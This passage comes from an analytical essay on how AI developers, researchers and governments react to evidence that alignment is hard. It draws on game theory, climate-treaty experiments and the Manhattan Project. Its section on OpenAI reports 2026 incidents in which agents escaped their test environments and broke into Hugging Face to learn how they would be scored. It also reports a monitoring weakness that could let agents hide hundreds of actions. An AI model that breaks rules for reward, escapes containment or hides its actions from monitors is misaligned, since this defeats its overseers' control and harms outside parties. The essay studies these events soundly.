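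These results deserve limited weight. The risk in the experiment was private, so it didn't test whether people would respond even less to a shared risk, as Tan's argument suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after planning the other two, and they caution that their exploratory findings about rivals' behaviour are associations that may not be causal. The players were also online volunteers who played the role of a company for a few minutes.

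### Rushing ahead of the rules

Evidence that alignment is hard makes regulation more likely, and a developer who expects regulation may hurry to act before it arrives. In 2008 the economist Hans-Werner Sinn called the fossil fuel version of this problem the "green paradox". An owner of coal or oil who expects strict climate policy in ten years may sell more now, while the fuel still has a market, so announcing a future policy can raise emissions today.

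The evidence for the paradox is mixed. In *Should We Be Worried About the Green Paradox?*, Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014) studied the US Acid Rain Program, which became law in 1990 and took effect in 1995. Coal prices fell between those dates, as the theory predicts, and there was some sign that power plants burned more coal. But the researchers found no increase in the use of high-sulphur coal, which the programme was meant to discourage, and concluded that market conditions and other regulations had prevented the paradox.

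Land protection provides clearer cases. The endangered red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines in North Carolina, and US law can stop owners from felling trees where it lives. Lueck and Michael, in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (2003), studied more than 1,000 forest plots between 1984 and 1990 and found that owners of plots closer to known woodpeckers were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger. Owners were removing the habitat before the birds arrived. List, Margolis and Osgood (2006) found that near Tucson, Arizona, the prospect of protection for a rare owl similarly led owners to develop their land about a year earlier.

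An AI developer is in a similar position to the landowners if the expected rules exempt models already on the market, or if a law takes effect years after it is announced. A developer can't finish a more powerful model as quickly as a landowner can fell a tree, but it can skip tests, release early or bring forward a training run.

Such a rush also requires developers to disagree with regulators about the risk. Take a developer with no rivals and the usual stakes, a gain of 10 from success and a loss of 90 if it loses control. Building now carries an 8% risk, so it is worth 2. A year of safety work would cut the risk to 5% and raise the value to 5. The developer will wait unless it thinks a ban is more than 60% likely to arrive in the meantime. If the bad news had convinced it that building now carries a 38% risk, building now would be worth −28, and it would not rush however likely a ban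 was. So the developers most likely to rush ahead of the rules are those who expect regulators to act on the bad news but don't believe it themselves. A company that ignores the harm to outsiders would behave in the same way even if it did believe the news.

Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School that competing firms may want industry-wide rules, because common constraints relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A firm that is racing out of fear has a reason to welcome a law that stops everyone at once. Regulators can encourage such support by enforcing rules sooner after announcing them and by applying them to existing models.

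### Does bad news make people give up?

Fatalism is the belief that nothing one does will affect the outcome. Bad news about alignment can justify it only if the news is evidence that safety work reduces the risk by less than people had thought. A high risk alone is no reason to stop that work, because when two rivals are racing in the game, cutting *p* from 81% to 80% is worth 0.9 to each of them, the same as cutting it from 21% to 20%.

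There is an economic argument that people will give up. Tan summarises work by Growiec and Prettner (2025), who find that a greater risk of extinction makes people more impatient. Someone who may not live to see later benefits, including those of preventing disaster, cares less about them and so invests less in prevention. This effect works through individual preferences, unlike Tan's cancellation, which occurs however patient the players are.

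The best-known text on giving up, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" essay, argues that people should keep trying to improve humanity's odds even though it will almost certainly fail at alignment. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published it on 1 April 2022, and the date left some readers unsure whether he meant it. He proposed that people count any improvement in the odds of survival as dignity, measured on a logarithmic scale where each doubling of the odds earns one more unit. On this scale, moving the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as moving it from 33% to 50%. This gives people who expect to fail a goal to work toward. But the second change saves more than a hundred times as many lives in expectation, so the scale is a poor guide to choosing between projects.

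Jeffrey Ladish replied in *Don't Die with Dignity; Instead Play to Your Outs* (2022) that he shared much of the pessimism but thought talk of dying with dignity would encourage resignation. He suggested acting like card players who are behind, who look for the cards that could still save them, their "outs", and play as if one will come. Yudkowsky's essay had warned that people who take this approach tend to add one convenient assumption after another, until they are solving a problem that doesn't exist. Both want people to keep working, but they disagree about which attitude will keep them at it. Yudkowsky has also stayed involved, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing against building superintelligence.

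*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 248 independent samples, with more than 27,000 participants in total, to examine how people respond to messages designed to frighten them. On average, the messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. The effect was larger when the message also told people that they could do something about the danger. The analysis found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired, which counts against the general claim that bad news breeds fatalism. But many of the messages were about health and recommended something a person could do alone, such as getting vaccinated, and hardly anyone can act so directly on alignment.

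Climate change is a closer parallel. *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested eleven short interventions on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. A text designed to provoke negative emotions about climate change increased willingness to share information the most, by 12.1%. But no intervention increased the effort people put into a tedious task that earned real tree planting, and several, including this text, reduced it. So alarming news may make people talk more about a problem but do slightly less laborious work on it. This is the best evidence here for something like fatalism, though a few minutes of low mood could also explain the drop in effort.

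*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Reading about AI as a threat to human existence made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms, such as bias and misinformation. The study did not test whether fear of doom makes people give up. Polls quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* suggest that the public is worried but not resigned. In October 2025, 53% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would one day destroy humanity, and in February 2026, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, while 2% said too slowly. These were separate polls, so they cannot show that the same people held both views.

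None of these studies showed alignment researchers strong evidence of difficulty and recorded what they did next. Researchers may react differently from the public because they can leave the field and know enough to tell when a finding has ruled out their own line of work. But the result about messages that offer a way to act probably applies to them too. If alignment were found to be at level 8 on the ten-level scale, where experiments come too late, researchers would still have reason to work on theory. Even at level 10, people could still try to stop anyone from building the AI.

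## How have developers and governments reacted to such evidence so far?

People in charge of a dangerous project have occasionally had to act on evidence about how dangerous it was. During the Second World War, physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. In 2026, OpenAI had to decide how to respond after its agents escaped the environments meant to contain them, and executives and politicians argued over whether the AI industry should slow down.

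### Would the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The physicists feared that a fission bomb would be hot enough to make the nitrogen in the air, or the hydrogen in the sea, undergo nuclear fusion. If each fusion released enough heat to set off the next, the reaction would keep spreading. Arthur Compton later said that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to Michigan to tell him about this beside a lake, where they could talk in secret. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that they decided to continue the work, because German scientists might be building a bomb too, and to have the physicists try to measure the risk in the meantime.

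Nitrogen fusion can spread through the air only if it heats the air faster than the air loses energy, mainly as radiation from its electrons. Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin found that the losses were always larger, even when they assumed the most dangerous value for anything they didn't know. At a temperature more than a hundred times higher than a fission bomb would produce, the reaction still fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. Hans Bethe, who led the theory group, said in 1982 that he hadn't believed in the danger "from the first minute".

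Some of his colleagues were a little less sure. The written version of the calculation dates from August 1946, a year after the first bomb test, Trinity. It concedes at the end that the air might burn in some less simple way, and calls for more work. Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the conclusions about Trinity rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to say this. Hours before Trinity, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the test would destroy the world. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) recounts that this annoyed General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, until he decided that the joke had calmed people down. James Conant, a senior science official, thought for a moment that the air had caught fire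 when the flash lasted longer than he expected.

By then, delaying the test would also have caused a diplomatic problem. President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and would have started negotiating without knowing whether he had a working bomb.

It is unclear whether anyone had decided beforehand what level of risk would stop the project. The limit of three in a million that Polborn recounts comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on an interview with Compton. Bethe said there had never been such a limit, because ignition was impossible and probabilities didn't come into it. Nautilus doubts how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that Compton probably did state the limit, because he never corrected the article.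 But it also finds nothing in the physicists' report from which anyone could derive a probability. So even if Compton did set a limit, the calculation could not have shown whether the risk exceeded it.

Very few people knew about any of this. The physicists circulated their report at Los Alamos, and it stayed classified until 1973. Daniel Ellsberg, who wrote about the episode in *The Doomsday Machine*, found no evidence that the scientists had told the country's civilian leaders. The whole project was secret, so the secrecy was not a reaction to the finding, but it left a handful of people to judge a risk to everyone and for decades kept outsiders from checking their work. After the physicist H. C. Dudley published an alarmed article in 1975, Bethe called the claim nonsense. Dudley had asked for someone to redo the calculations on a modern computer, and his article seems to have prompted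 a 1979 study at the Livermore weapons laboratory, which concluded that no nuclear explosion could ignite the air or the oceans.

Some scientists worried about what the public would think if it found out. In 1946, before the first underwater bomb test, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman warned that the case for taking even a tiny risk of such a catastrophe looked weak to an outsider. He feared the explosion less than the public reaction if people later learned that scientists had been careless. He thought that reaction might lead to the suppression of all scientific freedom. His letter reached Groves, but there is no clear sign that it changed anything.

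Albert Speer's suggestion that the same fear held Germany back is weak evidence of restraint. Nautilus instead attributes the lack of a serious German bomb project to the scientists' doubt that they could build a bomb in time to affect the war. The money went to the V-2 rocket.

In the Manhattan Project, reassuring evidence let a race continue, but the race had not stopped while the physicists were working out whether the experiment was safe, so the evidence removed no restraint. The reassurance was also correct. The physicists could calculate the answer before the experiment, using forces they understood well, and they knew which errors would lead them to underestimate the danger. Alignment researchers seldom have any of these advantages.

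### OpenAI's agents and two pauses

The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. After an independent investigation, METR reported on 26 August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently to find out how the test would score them. Rendall and colleagues cite that investigation, OpenAI's technical report and an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules when doing so helps them earn a reward.

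OpenAI's first large response came on 18 August. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. OpenAI described a narrower change, with a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release and a hold on its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August.

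In September a research model got limited internet access because OpenAI had set up its environment incorrectly. This time the company halted training of its most capable models almost at once. It then barred internet access and set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, to see what it had missed. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web uses. Brotli's developers released updated versions after OpenAI reported the problem, so the search also made systems outside OpenAI safer.

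OpenAI's September pause in frontier training lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. No law required the pause, and it was more than the bleaker models would lead one to expect. But it was far shorter than the slowdowns those models call for, which last more than four years in Gan's case. On Gan's illustrative figures, an 11-day halt by all three laboratories would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 74%.

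The pause may have been worth more than that, because OpenAI used it to repair its containment. The repairs made it harder for a misbehaving model to escape but did not change what the models try to do. In the two-rival game, better containment lowers *p* but leaves alignment just as hard. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, a developer has less reason to keep to a slower pace when its danger falls but its alignment research does not advance. OpenAI restarted training as soon as it was satisfied with its containment, which fits that prediction, though any company would do the same after a security failure.

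OpenAI based its case for restarting on its own tests, reporting that "we did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. A route that takes some effort could still exist, and finding several unknown flaws is a reason to think that others remain. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research published findings from a pilot review earlier in the year, which had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its live safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that they had not verified the fixes.

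OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, a delay twice as long as the pause itself. During that time, a rival relying on OpenAI's public statements could not have known that the pause was over. This matters for whether rivals will hold back together, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a slowdown is harder to sustain the longer a firm can advance before others notice.

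### The call to pace the frontier

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Fudenberg and Koh record that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to build the tools needed for pacing, which is a smaller request than a slowdown and easier to sign.

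These statements are consistent with the restraint that the stag hunt allows, but they are weak evidence for it. An executive would endorse a joint slowdown in a prisoner's dilemma too, because each side wants the other to slow down. The two games differ in whether a company holds back when it believes its rival is already doing so, and the statements don't show what a company would do in that case.

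When the danger is low enough in Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms earn more if both race than if both pace, so neither would sincerely want an agreement. The endorsements count slightly against this possibility, because executives who meant what they wrote either think the danger is larger or care about losses that fall on people outside their companies.

Critics offer a less flattering explanation for leading companies' support, that government intervention could mainly protect those companies and their profits. A rule that slows everyone preserves the leaders' position even if alignment turns out to be easy. Leading companies could therefore be expected to support such rules whether they feared the technology or wanted to protect their lead. Support from a company that was behind, and would stay behind under the rules, would be better evidence that fear of the technology was the motive.

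Letting in outside evaluators is a more informative reaction than endorsing a slowdown, because a company can do it alone and gives something up by doing it. Anthropic committed to that part of Amodei's plan without waiting for others, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators who see a company's strongest internal models could also shorten delays like the one after OpenAI's restart, provided the company lets them publish what they find. In the episode Christiano described, METR researchers spent weeks with Anthropic's private data but could not publish their findings.

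### The American government's answer

Two days after the essay, the *New York Times* reported President Trump's view that a smart president was all it would take to rein in AI. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his insistence that the United States is ahead of China and will stay there. They also quote Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who wrote in August about the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", after the Hugging Face attack but before OpenAI announced its pause.

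The evidence of 2026 failed to change a position that politicians already held. That may fit Tan's prediction that bad news about a shared danger fails to slow anyone down, but it isn't evidence that alarming news makes governments speed up. In 2024 a congressional commission on US–China relations had already recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The administration's determination to clear away regulation in order to win the race was not a response to the incidents either.

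The president's statements also do not reveal what he thinks about alignment, because his argument is about China and not the chance of losing control. Someone who thinks *p* is close to zero could make that argument, but so could someone who thinks *p* is high and is sure that China will race regardless, because racing is then still the better reply in the two-rival game. To change their minds, the first would need evidence that alignment is hard, while the second would need evidence about China, such as Rendall and colleagues' judgement that it does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

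### How the predicted reactions compare with the record

| Predicted reaction | Closest case | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026 | Real, but brief, and aimed at containment |
| Racing | The US government in 2026; the Manhattan Project | Both were racing before the evidence arrived |
| Secrecy | The ignition report, classified until 1973; the late news of OpenAI's restart | Partial: the first was part of general wartime secrecy, and the reason for the second is unknown |
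| Rush | The Trinity test, just before Potsdam | Weak: the deadline came from diplomacy |
| Complacency | Researchers who became less worried early in 2026 | Partial: individuals changed their minds, and some changed jobs |
| Fatalism | None | The letter's signatories asked for action |

The evidence is clearest for restraint, while secrecy is harder to judge than the table suggests. OpenAI published a technical report about the July attack, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. But the victim made the attack public first, so OpenAI could not have kept it quiet. OpenAI's decision to announce the September incident, which it had contained itself, is better evidence of openness.

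Complacency requires reassuring evidence, and there was less of that in 2026 than alarming evidence. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success at aligning AGI could make governments, companies and society complacent. They compare this with nuclear weapons, where the absence of a nuclear war has led states to behave as if deterrence will work forever. Such a record proves little, since deterrence with a 1% chance of failing each year would still have about a 45% chance of lasting 80 years. A developer with a few years of well-behaved models has much less evidence, and each new model may differ from earlier ones in ways that successive years of deterrence do not.

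The closest recent case is Adrià Garriga-Alonso's decision to leave his AI safety job, which was sensible if his optimism is justified. One person's decision doesn't show that any company cut its precautions. Companies also have many commercial reasons to release models and spend more on computing power, so a faster release could seldom be traced to good news about alignment. The best example of reassuring evidence followed by faster development is again from October, when OpenAI tested its repairs, judged the results good enough, and resumed training.

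The open letter is evidence against fatalism, since people who think nothing can help don't usually petition governments. But signing takes only a minute, and the climate study by Vlasceanu and colleagues suggests that speaking up may not lead to laborious work. The number of signatories is therefore a poor guide to how many researchers will take up the slow work the letter asks for.

### Why the record is hard to read

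An incident depends on what a model tries to do, how well its developer has contained it and how closely anyone is watching, which is why Christiano and the essay in Social Europe drew opposite lessons from the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI responded with tighter networks and better monitoring, but that doesn't mean it thinks alignment is easy. Containment is the part of the problem that a company can improve in 11 days, so a company might have spent the pause the same way whether it thought alignment was very hard or nearly solved.

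OpenAI also had reasons to stop that were unrelated to the long-term danger. Its agents had broken into another company's systems, which brings legal and commercial trouble, and agents that can escape a test can also damage their developer. These motives and concern about alignment both favored stopping, and no public information shows which mattered more. The legal and commercial motives might not favor stopping if a model's flaw was worrying but had harmed nobody.

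The public record is also skewed. Companies have good reason to announce a pause and to keep quiet about speeding up after an alarming internal result. An outside victim can force a disclosure, as Hugging Face did, but a failure that stays inside the company has no such victim. The known cases therefore probably make developers look more cautious and open than they are.

These cases also have no baseline, so nobody knows how long OpenAI would have delayed its largest training run if its agents had stayed inside their test. The company reacted more quickly in September than in July, perhaps because it had learned from the first incident, but perhaps only because the second happened in its own research environment, where it was easier to notice. If developers published the planned start dates of their large training runs, outsiders could at least measure how much a piece of evidence had shifted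 those dates.

The Manhattan Project cannot fill this gap either. The physicists are often praised for checking whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere before they tested one, but their calculation was reassuring, so Compton never had to act on his statement that he would rather accept Nazi rule than a risk to all humanity.

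## Should any actor prefer not to learn how hard alignment is?

Chosen ignorance means passing up evidence that one could easily get. Few people would say that the physicists at Los Alamos should have skipped their calculation about the atmosphere, or that OpenAI should have restarted training without setting agents to look for holes in its containment. But in case (a) of the two-rival game, where both sides were already holding back, learning the answer together lowered each side's payoff by 0.9. People also avoid evidence because they doubt their own resolve, or because knowing would oblige them to act.

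### Can rivals agree not to look?

Both sides in case (a) pause because they think *p* is equally likely to be 2% or 38%. Each would still gain by privately finding out the answer, whatever the other does, so the decision to look is a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would prefer that neither looked, but both look. Mattsson and colleagues give a simpler example, in which two players each search one of two places for a treasure. If only one player knows where it is, that player gets three-quarters of its value on average and the other gets a quarter. If both know, each gets half, as when neither knows.

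The rivals could promise each other not to study how hard alignment is, but that promise would be harder to police than a pause on large training runs. Outsiders have some chance of noticing a large run because it needs many chips and a lot of electricity, whereas a few researchers can study deception in a small model undetected. Universities and other companies would also keep publishing their findings, which both rivals could read.

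Refusing to look can also arouse suspicion. If a cheap test for deception exists and most companies run it, outsiders will suspect that a company that doesn't run it fears the result. The suspicion is weaker when the test is expensive or few companies run it.

If alignment is hard, the danger *p* is 38% whether or not anyone has measured it. That does no harm while the pause lasts, because nobody is building. But if the pause breaks for an unrelated reason, such as a change of government, both sides will race at an expected payoff of −34.2 each, without the bad news that might have stopped them.

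### What climate treaties suggest

Economists have studied chosen ignorance most thoroughly in climate negotiations, where countries must decide whether to sign a treaty before or after they know how much harm warming will do. *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Kolstad 2003) reviews the early work, whose findings conflict partly because it covers two kinds of uncertainty. Ignorance tends to help when countries don't know which of them will gain and which will lose. The political scientist Oran Young argued that parties behind such a "veil of uncertainty" can agree on terms that look fair from every position. In a three-country model by Na and Shin, all three stay in a treaty if they negotiate before they learn who benefits most, but some may leave if they negotiate afterwards.

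When countries are all unsure about the same fact, such as whether a remedy works, ignorance often hurts. Cooper studied international agreements against infectious disease and concluded that countries cooperated only once they had largely settled how their actions affected the outcome. A finding about alignment could resolve this kind of shared uncertainty by showing everyone how dangerous AI is, but it could also reveal that one developer's methods are better than another's.

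Kolstad and, later, Ulph, Pintassilgo and Finus (2018), in *Uncertainty, Learning and International Environmental Agreements*, analyse the shared kind with the same simple model. Each of *N* identical countries chooses whether to pollute. Polluting gives a country a benefit of 1 and does damage *γ* to every country, including itself. Each country would rather pollute because *γ* is below 1, but all would be better off if none did because *γN* is above 1.

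No court enforces the treaty, so it lasts only if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Members decide together whether to cut pollution, and cutting is worthwhile for them only if there are at least $1/\gamma$ of them, where $\gamma$ is higher when pollution does more damage. The stable treaty has exactly that many members, rounded up, because if one left, the rest would stop cutting. The treaty therefore has fewer members when pollution does more damage.

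Suppose there are 20 countries, and *γ* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.2. (These numbers are illustrative and don't come from either paper.) The table shows the countries' total payoff compared with a world where nobody pollutes.

| When countries learn *γ* | Members if damage is low | Members if damage is high | Total payoff, low | Total payoff, high | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 7 | 7 | −13 | −39 | −26 |
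| Before joining | 10 | 5 | −10 | −45 | −27.5 |
| After joining, before cutting | 5 | 5 | −20 | −45 | −32.5 |

Learning before joining makes the treaty slightly larger on average, with 7.5 members instead of 7. But the treaty is large when damage is low and small when damage is high, so the countries do worse overall. They do worst if they join first and adjust to the news afterwards, because the five members stop cutting if the damage turns out to be low. Kolstad shows that joining first can also produce a larger treaty than not learning at all, but only when high damage is unlikely enough.

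Ulph and colleagues ran 500,000 simulations with randomly chosen parameter values. When countries cared only about the average outcome, never learning was best in about 87% of cases, and learning before joining a treaty was best in 11%. The result depends heavily on attitudes to risk. On a standard scale where 0 means indifference to risk, never learning and learning were best about equally often at 0.5. Learning before joining was best in 62% of cases at 1 and in 92% at 20. Cautious countries that don't know how high the damage will be give more weight to the chance that it is high, so they form the small treaty that high damage would support, and ignorance no longer produces a bigger one.

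Most governments are presumably averse to catastrophe, which counts in favour of learning. Ulph and colleagues suggest that this aversion may explain why countries took so long to reach a substantial climate agreement. But their model has only one period, and nobody pollutes while waiting for the answer. AI developers who wait for better evidence before negotiating will be building stronger systems in the meantime.

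The model also applies better to a crowded industry than to a contest between two powers. Its treaties shrink because a few members are enough to make cutting worthwhile, so everyone else can stay out. If there are only two countries and the problem is worth solving together but not alone, $1/\gamma$ lies between 1 and 2, and the stable treaty includes both countries whatever they learn.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

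Laboratory experiments suggest the opposite. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend and a separate €20 that they could lose but not spend. They could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1, and each chip bought paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost about €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

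| What the group knew | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 150, loss €15 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| Threshold 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss €15 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| Both uncertain | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be didn't reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold that would trigger it made cooperation collapse. Of the 20 groups that didn't know the threshold, 16 were certain to suffer the loss, and the other four had at least an 80% chance of it. These 20 groups proposed higher targets than other groups did, at about 166 chips, but bought only half that many.

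The reason is that when the threshold is known, each player's share can decide whether the group reaches it. If the others buy 135 chips, the last 15 save each player €15. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that "nature herself enforces an agreement". If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip cuts the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That chip costs €1 but is worth only €0.20 to its buyer, €0.15 from the lower risk plus the €0.05 every player gets from each chip. It is worth €2 to the whole group, so all ten players would like everyone to buy, but each would rather not buy one.

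Better evidence helps in this game only if it is very precise. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range step by step. An extra chip repays its buyer only when the range is less than about 16 chips wide, and the results changed sharply on either side of that line. (The groups in the top and bottom rows appear to be the 2012 groups again.)

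| Where the threshold might lie | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Those groups had all their information from the start, whereas evidence about alignment will arrive while the race is under way. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested a situation closer to this. In their experiment, 240 people played in groups of six over ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and could pay up to $4 a round into a common fund. If the fund ended below a threshold, everyone in the group lost 90% of what they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it lay between $0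 and $240, and some of these received an unexpected warning in round 6 that narrowed the range.

A warning that the threshold lay between $84 and $156 made little difference. Of the groups that received it, 40% raised $120, compared with 30% of those that got no warning and 90% of those that knew the threshold. When the warning narrowed the range to between $108 and $132, 70% of groups raised $120. With only ten groups in each condition, that improvement was not statistically significant, but the rise in contributions after the warning was significant. Only two of those ten groups raised the $132 that would have removed the danger, which would have cost each player $22.

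These experiments are strong evidence against staying ignorant of where a shared danger begins, but they also suggest that a partial answer won't do much good. Nobody expects alignment research to be accurate to within a few per cent about where control fails. Some results could come close in practice, such as showing that an oversight method stops working once a model can recognise its tests. A general finding that alignment is "hard" would be more like learning that the loss is €20 instead of €10, without learning where the danger begins.

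The students also faced a different choice from the rivals in case (a). Each student's chip was one of many, so it seemed almost worthless when the threshold was unknown. Either rival can end a shared pause by breaking it, so neither can dismiss its own part as unimportant. Ignorance may therefore preserve a pause between two rivals but ruin an effort in which many companies each contribute a little, such as shared safety research. In other versions of the experiment, players did not even know how likely each threshold was, and cooperation suffered particularly badly. Much of the uncertainty about alignment is of this kind, where nobody has a sound basis for the odds. Groups in those versions coped better when members signalled early that they would contribute and shared the burden fairly.

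### Avoiding evidence to stay in control of oneself

A person who can't rely on their own future resolve may have a reason to avoid good news. *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) models someone deciding whether to consume something that may harm them later. The person can learn for free how harmful it is, but gives immediate pleasure too much weight each time they choose and can't commit to future choices. Such a person may rationally stop learning. Carrillo and Mariotti show that every outcome with this kind of ignorance is better for all of the person's successive selves than learning everything.

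A company could be in the same position. Suppose its leaders gain 10 from a successful launch and lose 90 if they lose control, and know that they will count the loss at only half its size when the launch is close. Today they would launch only if *p* were below 10%, but when the time comes they will launch if it is below about 18%. If they think *p* is equally likely to be 15% or 35%, they won't launch without further evidence. If they find out that it is 15%, they will launch, which is worth −5 by today's judgement. There is a 50% chance of this, so the evidence is worth −2.5 overall. If the lower possibility were 2% instead of 15%, launching at 2% would be worth 8 by today's judgement, so finding out would be worth 4.

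So ignorance helps these leaders only if good news would put *p* between 10% and 18%, and only if they have no better way to restrain themselves. The person in Carrillo and Mariotti's model cannot make binding commitments, but a company can sign contracts, give a board the power to block a launch, or support a law that applies to itself.

Ignorance can instead serve as an excuse. In an experiment in *Strategic self-ignorance*, 58% of people choosing restaurant-style meals ignored free information about calories, which led those most at risk to eat significantly more. The proposed explanation is guilt, since people who don't know the harm can enjoy the meal more freely. Unlike Carrillo and Mariotti's person, who holds back without information and could be tempted by it, the diners ate without information that could have stopped them. AI companies in 2026 are building quickly without knowing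 how hard alignment is, which makes their ignorance more like the diners'.

### Avoiding evidence to avoid a duty

Evidence of danger can oblige a company to act, or make it liable for not acting. Suppose a developer gains 10 from a successful release but bears only 10 of the 90 that everyone would lose if the AI escaped control. As before, *p* is equally likely to be 2% or 38%. Releasing without a test is worth 6 to the developer on average. If it tests first and must shelve the model when *p* is 38%, it gets 9.6 half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of 4.8. The test leaves the developer 1.2 worse off, even though running it is free. Counting the whole loss, testing first is better than releasing without a test by 14.

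The law limits this strategy because a court can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In the Enron fraud trial, the judge told jurors to be sceptical of defendants who claimed ignorance. But a prosecutor has to show that the defendant avoided the facts on purpose, and a company can often give innocent reasons for not running an expensive experiment that nobody requires. Liability also comes after the harm, which is too late if the harm is a permanent loss of control.

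A rule that a developer must treat a model as dangerous until it has passed a test works better, because the developer can no longer release without testing. The developer then chooses between 0 and 4.8, and so tests. Likewise, a company's own safety policy of stopping if it finds a certain capability gives staff a reason not to find it, unless the policy also specifies which tests they must run and when.

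### Who would gain from not knowing?

A leading developer has little strategic reason to stay ignorant. Suppose one side in case (a) would win a race 70% of the time. If both sides learn that *p* is 2%, they race, and the leader can expect 2.1 while the trailing side can expect −5.7. Before the finding, the pause gave each of them 0. The finding is therefore worth about 1.1 to the leader, since the news is good half the time. Ignorance might free a leader from the duties that follow bad news, but only until others test its released models or its agents get out and break into somebody else's systems. The leader's own model is also the one most likely to escape first.

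The trailing developer loses about 2.9 from the same finding, so it has a stronger preference that nobody investigate. Staying ignorant itself doesn't help, because the pause's survival depends on what the leader believes. If there is no pause, the trailing developer may want to avoid evidence that would make its shortcuts hard to defend, like the diners who avoided learning the calories. But it can't avoid the evidence for long if the leader publishes, and it would still bear part of the harm from any catastrophe its shortcuts cause.

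Governments can use uncertainty to put off a decision they dislike. In March 2001 President George W. Bush wrote to four senators opposing the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, partly because of "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge". Kolstad notes that the European Union acknowledged the same uncertainty and concluded that delay could make the damage worse. A government that wants to race ahead with AI could say that nobody has proved alignment is hard, and avoid funding research that might prove it. This works at home only until somebody else funds that research, and it makes coordination with other countries harder. Abraham and colleagues expect the incentives to keep favouring acceleration until countries can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the risks. A government that avoids the evidence cannot contribute to that knowledge, and will find it harder to persuade a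 rival that it takes the danger seriously.

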